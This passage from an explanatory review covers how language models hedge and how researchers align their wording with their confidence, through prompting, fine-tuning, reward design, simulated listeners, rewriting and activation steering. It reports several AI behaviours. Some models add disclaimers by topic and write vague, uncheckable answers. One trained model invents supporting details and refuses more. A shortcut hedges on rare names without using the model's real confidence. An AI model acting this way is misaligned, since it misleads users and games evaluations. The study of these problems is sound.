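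The result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning. After reasoning, its confidence was a better guide to which solutions to trust than the confidence of models trained with the other two methods compared.

Some reasoning training instead adds unnecessary hedges, as it did for the Llama model that Gani and colleagues tested. The model was trained on long reasoning texts, so it may have copied their expressions of doubt along with their methods.

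### Cautions triggered by topic

Unnecessary hedges probably have other causes too, though the evidence for them is thinner. A developer worried about harm or lawsuits might add a caution to every example answer about medicine, law or money, or tell raters to favour answers that have one. The topic would then predict the caution better than the model's own uncertainty does, and the model could learn to hedge whenever the topic comes up. Even without such a policy, the model could learn the same habit by imitating professionals, who often add standard cautions to what they write for the public.

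The medical disclaimers described earlier fit this account. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually added them to answers about mental health but almost never to those about drug safety, and differences in its uncertainty probably don't explain the gap. We can't tell from the figures which part of training was responsible, but OpenAI has asked for cautions by type of situation. Its old rule on imminent harm required the model to admit its lack of expertise.

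The closest experimental evidence is about vagueness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write specific and vague versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology. Four reward models favoured the vague versions more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human judges on over half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may penalise them less.

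An answer can be vague without containing hedges. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" has no qualifier, but it commits the writer to very little. A reward model can therefore give "I'm not sure" a low score and still score noncommittal text highly, which would teach a chatbot to avoid both admitting doubt and making claims that a reader could check.

Researchers could test whether a topic triggers hedges by comparing how often a model hedges on medical questions it always answers the same way and on medical questions where its answers vary. They would also need questions about a less sensitive subject, such as sport, with the same two levels of consistency. If the model hedged equally often on both medical sets and rarely on both sports sets, its hedges would depend on the topic and not on the model's uncertainty.

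## Methods for matching words to confidence

A developer can correct a model's hedging by changing its instructions, training it further, rewriting its finished answers, or adjusting its activations as it writes. Some of these methods match the wording to how consistently the model answers, so that "probably" means it would usually give the same answer again. Others use answers graded for correctness, and "probably" then means that such answers are usually right.

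### Prompting

The simplest method is to ask the model to express its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tried four short requests, ranging from a direct instruction to a request to express uncertainty as a person would. The wording hardly mattered, and the best request differed from model to model. They then tested 12 more elaborate strategies on five models. Step-by-step instructions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's cMFG, the faithfulness score that weights all confidence levels equally, from 0.59 to 0.66, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 0.60 to 0.61. Giving Gemini a personality lowered its score to 0.55.

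The MetaFaith method draws on *metacognition*, the awareness of one's own thinking. A developer gives a strong model a "master" prompt that describes a metacognitive strategy, and that model writes instructions for the chatbot. The developer then puts those instructions in the system prompt, which the chatbot receives before each conversation. The best strategy describes the chatbot as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging phrases.

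To find out which part helped, the researchers also tested prompts with the phrases but not the metacognitive description. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. Ranges cover prompts written by GPT-4o and by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Plain request | Hedging phrases only | Phrases and metacognitive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
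| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The phrases alone account for between half and three-quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit may come from giving the model a better vocabulary. Liu and colleagues, however, call the metacognitive description crucial.

Across ten datasets, MetaFaith raised average cMFG by up to 0.24 over a plain request and left accuracy largely unchanged. Human judges preferred its answers 83% of the time. But uniform hedging can score at least as high as the best result in the table, 0.75, so that score doesn't prove that the hedges are selective.

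### Fine-tuning on the model's own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method Eikema and colleagues developed, trains a model on its own answers after adding hedges that match its consistency. For a question about a little-known painter's birth year, it might work like this:

1. The model answers ten times, giving 1874 six times and 1876 four times.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step because nearly all their short answers made only one claim.)
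3. A smaller model compares each answer with the other nine. Five of the nine agree with an answer of 1874, so its confidence is 0.56. Three of the nine agree with an answer of 1876, so its confidence is 0.33.
4. A table based on studies of how people read probability words gives "likely" for 0.56 and "somewhat doubtful" for 0.33. Another language model works the hedge into the sentence.
5. The program joins the hedged claims into a new answer and adds it to the training data.

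The training data includes all ten answers, even the four that give 1876. The aim is to change the model's wording without changing how often it gives each answer, so it should still answer 1874 about 60% of the time, but now say "likely" when it does.

Unlike a fixed "I don't know" label, these hedges depend on the model, so a model that gave 1874 every time would learn to state it as certain. The method doesn't need an answer key. Its labels describe the model that produced the samples, so the developer would have to generate them again after a major update. For 5,654 questions, making the training data took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

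For OLMo2 13B, cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.58 with a request to hedge to 0.78 after tuning. The tuned model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets that weren't in the training data, although these also consist of short factual questions. Its accuracy was at most 3.6 percentage points below that of the original model under its ordinary prompt. The gap was larger when the original model was asked to hedge. On Natural Questions, one of the two other sets, the original model with that request got 48.0% right and the tuned model got 41.4%.

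The tuned model's wording can also be odd. On PopQA, more than half of its answers included "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge matches the model's low confidence, but the answer reads as a denial of something nobody had suggested. "I don't know. My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but that's probably wrong" would be clearer. A different set of hedges scored 0.80, so a developer can probably improve the phrasing without making it less faithful.

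Tuning also made some answers less faithful. The largest drops were on questions where the model was confident, because it had learned to word those answers too cautiously.

### Rewards for honest percentages

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to give an accurate percentage with each answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so overstating confidence costs the model nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome:

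reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *q* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

The squared gap is the quantity that the Brier score averages. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected squared gap is again (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting that from *p*, the expected value of *y*, gives an expected reward of

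*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating the true probability, *q* = *p*. Its average score is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the painter was born in 1874 and a 30% chance that it was 1876. Answering 1874 with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, while answering 1876 with 30% confidence earns 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in 1874 lowers the average reward for that answer to 0.27.

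Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the penalty, −(*q* − *y*)², an honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average, and the model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd year, such as 3024, with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, the absurd answer earns 0, while the honest one earns 0.36 on average.

The penalty must also have a limit. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. With that penalty, an honest 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, so the absurd year would again score higher.

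Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs. Each question required facts from two of the paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of those from two-thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence value. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and with one rewarded only for right answers.

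| Test questions | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Right answers and honest confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

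On familiar questions, the combined reward almost eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other datasets, calibration error was roughly half that of the untrained model, but stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

Most of the improvement on familiar questions came from getting the overall level of confidence right. The model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by saying 62% every time. Its AUROC was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the token probabilities of the model rewarded only for right answers. On the other datasets, the trained percentages did better than token probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), which is stronger evidence that the training taught something useful.

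The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When the model rewarded only for right answers was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained on the combined reward was told to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses shortened from 249 tokens to 113.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Training the model beforehand on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1 lowered the error further, to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without those examples.

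This method produces numbers, which a chatbot still has to turn into words. Numbers make it easier to decide when to hedge, because a system can compare the chance of error, 1 − *q*, directly with the threshold for the stakes involved.

### Training with a simulated reader

An accurate percentage may not help if the rest of the answer sounds much more certain. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore trained models on how a listener would react to the whole answer.

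They sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second language model played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. The researchers told it to ignore what it knew and removed the answer itself from the text, so that it had to judge by the wording. They then ranked the possible results:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
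3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

This ranking treats a missing hedge as worse than an unnecessary one. The researchers paired better and worse answers to the same question and trained the model to favour the better ones.

They also tested how the training affected people's judgments. Five annotators judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after training, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers the annotators knew. That left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a drop of 47%. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 31 from the original model and 30 from the trained one.

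Better hedging accounts for only part of the improvement, because the trained model also said "I don't know" more often, and people can reject that answer without carefully chosen hedges. In a larger automated test, the model declined to answer about 25% of questions, compared with less than 1% before training.

The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Mistral-7B's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.39. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90, partly because the model declined more questions.

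The listener responded to anything that sounded confident, so the model learned to express confidence through more than hedges. It added details to high-confidence answers and sometimes took a rude tone. After correctly giving December as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it claimed 100% confidence and gave the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The added details are a bigger concern because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often invent supporting stories, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. Their training checked only the final answer, so a correct answer could be ranked highest even if it came with false details.

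Band and colleagues' *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (2024), which appeared shortly before LACIE, applied a similar idea to passages with many claims. According to Eikema and colleagues, the model first learns from summaries of its own repeated answers, and reinforcement learning then makes its hedges better reflect how often its claims are correct. A simulated reader uses each passage to forecast the answers to related questions, and the model receives a higher reward when those forecasts are accurate. This suits long answers better than LACIE's single decision to accept or reject, because a reader may need to trust some claims in a passage more than others.

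Yona and colleagues cite a later method, introduced by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2025, that uses collaborative games in which a group of models earns a reward for reaching the right answer together. A model that overstates a guess can mislead its partners and lose the reward for the whole group. Other researchers use simulated readers to choose the wording after the model has answered.

### Rewriting the finished answer

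*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (May 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and edits its answers. It uses a list of hedges, each paired with a probability distribution for how readers interpret it. To build each distribution, the method had one language model put the hedge into a set of statements and three others repeatedly rate how confident the results sounded. The more the ratings differed, the wider the distribution.

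Suppose 13 of 20 answers give 1874 as the painter's birth year:

1. The system represents this as a distribution with an average of 0.65. More samples would make the distribution narrower.
2. It corrects the average using graded answers from the same model. If answers with this level of agreement are right only 45% of the time, it lowers the average to 0.45.
3. It finds the five hedges whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, in spread as well as average.
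4. An editing model rewrites the answer with those hedges as a guide, perhaps as "She may have been born in 1874."

The correction in step 2 has the same form as Li and Steyvers's equation for how people learn to adjust for an AI's bias. Here the system makes the adjustment, so readers don't have to learn to make it themselves.

The paper tested five models on academic questions, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. When confidence came from agreement among 20 answers, rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on the subject used for the correction and by 30% to 62% on other subjects. The editing model's wording matched the intended confidence more closely when it was given the list of hedges as well as the distribution.

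The three models that rated the hedges also scored the rewritten answers, so the improvement may be smaller for human readers. Calibration error can fall just because a method hedges every answer equally, so a developer should also report AUROC for the rewritten answers.

### Steering the activations

Another method changes the wording while the model is writing. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), Ji, Yu and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that controls how uncertain its answers sound. They collected two groups of questions, those the model answered with the most expressed doubt and those it answered with the least, and recorded its activations at the last token of each question. They then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get the direction.

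Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. The same multiple had much less effect on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, so each model needs its own multiple. A direction found with one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

Ji and colleagues then used steering to bring expressed doubt closer to the model's semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. These are the averages over three collections of short factual questions:

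| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Wrong answers | 32.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| Refusals | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |
| Correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

After steering, the share of Llama's responses that were wrong but sounded confident fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. About 7 points of that roughly 10-point drop came from the model giving fewer wrong answers as it refused more often, and only about 3 came from wrong answers that now had a suitable hedge. Refusals also account for most of Mistral's improvement. A developer who wants hedged answers instead of refusals would therefore get only part of the reported benefit.

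### Cost, transfer and unnecessary hedges

| Method | What it needs | Extra work per answer | Evidence on new subjects | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith | A system prompt | A longer prompt | Higher scores across ten datasets | Hedges can differ by claim |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Model weights and unlabelled questions | A few more words | Similar scores on two other sets of short questions | Untested |
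| Reward for honest percentages | Model weights and an answer key | Up to about 160 more tokens | Better than before, but 21 points off on average | One percentage per answer |
| LACIE | Model weights, an answer key and a simulated listener | Little | More truthful on common misconceptions | One final answer per response |
| Rewriting | Graded answers and an editing model | Up to 20 samples and a rewrite | Calibration error 30% to 62% lower | One estimate for the whole response |
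| Steering | Access to activations | An estimate of semantic entropy | Same direction works on three trivia sets | Tested on short answers |

A developer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can use MetaFaith or rewriting. MetaFaith takes much less compute, but rewriting can use evidence about which answers were wrong. A developer with access to the weights can do the compute-intensive sampling or grading during training, and then answer each question with close to the normal amount of compute.

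Steering usually needs several samples to compute semantic entropy, but Ji and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate it from the question. Using the probe instead of samples lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.80 to 0.74 on one trivia collection and from 0.66 to 0.57 on another. The probe may therefore work badly where errors are already hard to detect.

The results on new subjects aren't directly comparable, because the papers use different scores and kinds of questions. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning may seem to transfer better than the reward for honest percentages partly because it is easier to match words to the model's own consistency than to match percentages to the truth. Its new questions also resembled its training questions, whereas Damani and colleagues trained on one kind of question and tested on others that included mathematics and graduate-level science.

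Longer answers are more likely to contain an unnecessary hedge. Suppose a method wrongly hedges 3% of the facts a model knows well, and the mistakes are independent. Then 3% of answers with one such fact would contain an unnecessary hedge, compared with about 26% of answers with ten.

The published figures give little evidence of how often these methods add hedges to facts the model knows. After steering, the average doubt expressed in right answers rose from 0.17 to 0.20 for Llama and from 0.06 to 0.10 for Mistral, on a scale from 0 to 1. In LACIE's human test, people rejected seven right answers from the trained model and six from the original. Both results are reassuring, but they mix easy facts with hard ones. A better test would use several hundred facts the model always gets right, such as the capital of Paraguay, and count the hedges before and after applying each method.

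Developers can also avoid some unnecessary qualifiers by leaving high-confidence claims plain, which would make the remaining qualifiers easier to notice. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning instead adds "It is certain" when confidence is above 0.9, even to facts that need no comment.

### Testing whether a model uses its own confidence

Yona and colleagues warn about a shortcut in which a model hedges whenever a question includes a rare name. A model that does this can score well in ordinary tests without using its own confidence.

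Suppose a test has 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure ones. The model answers consistently on 90 of the famous questions and only 10 of the obscure ones. If it hedged every obscure question and no famous ones, it would make the right choice 180 times out of 200. To expose the shortcut, researchers would need more questions from the two uncommon groups:

| | Model's answers agree | Model's answers vary |
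|---|---|---|
| Famous person | Neither rule hedges | Only a model that uses its confidence hedges |
| Obscure person | Only a model that follows the shortcut hedges | Both rules hedge |

With equal numbers in all four groups, the shortcut would be right only half the time.

Even this test could miss a shortcut based on something the researchers hadn't considered. A stronger test would change what the model knows and keep the question the same. Researchers could teach a model the birth years of 100 obscure painters until it recalled them consistently, then ask about those painters and 100 others. If the model uses its own confidence, it should stop hedging on the painters it has learned about but still hedge on the rest, whereas if it reacts to rare names, it should hedge on both groups. The second group serves as a control, because training on plain statements might make the model drop hedges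 everywhere.

Yona and colleagues point to three other approaches:

- **Concept injection** (Lindsey, 2025) adds a known pattern to the model's activations and checks whether the model reports it. A version for hedging would have to change the model's confidence in an answer. Steering along Ji and colleagues' direction wouldn't be enough, because it can change the wording directly.
- **Cross-model evaluations** (Binder and colleagues, among others) compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. If a model's hedges matched another model's consistency as closely as its own, they would probably reflect the difficulty of the question.
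- **Strategic games** (Ackerman, 2026) reward a model for using its confidence, for example by deciding whether to answer a question or pass it to a partner. They test the model's choices, so it can't succeed just by copying the style of a careful writer.

Steering is especially open to this doubt. Ji and colleagues found their direction from activations at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer, so the direction could partly represent how obscure the subject is. Adding it would still make the model hedge, perhaps because the model then treats a familiar subject as a rare one. Their results before steering partly fit this suspicion. For Llama, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on general trivia but only 0.05 on PopQA, where most subjects are obscure and a rule based on rare names could barely distinguish between them.

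Yax and colleagues provide better evidence that models can learn to use their own state. They found that trained confidence tracked the consistency of a model's answers, even on unfamiliar topics. But they measured a number from a trained head, and a model could have that information and still choose its hedges based on the topic.

Hedging whenever a name is rare would also work less well as models improve. Each new model is more accurate about obscure people, so the same rule would hedge more claims that are reliable.
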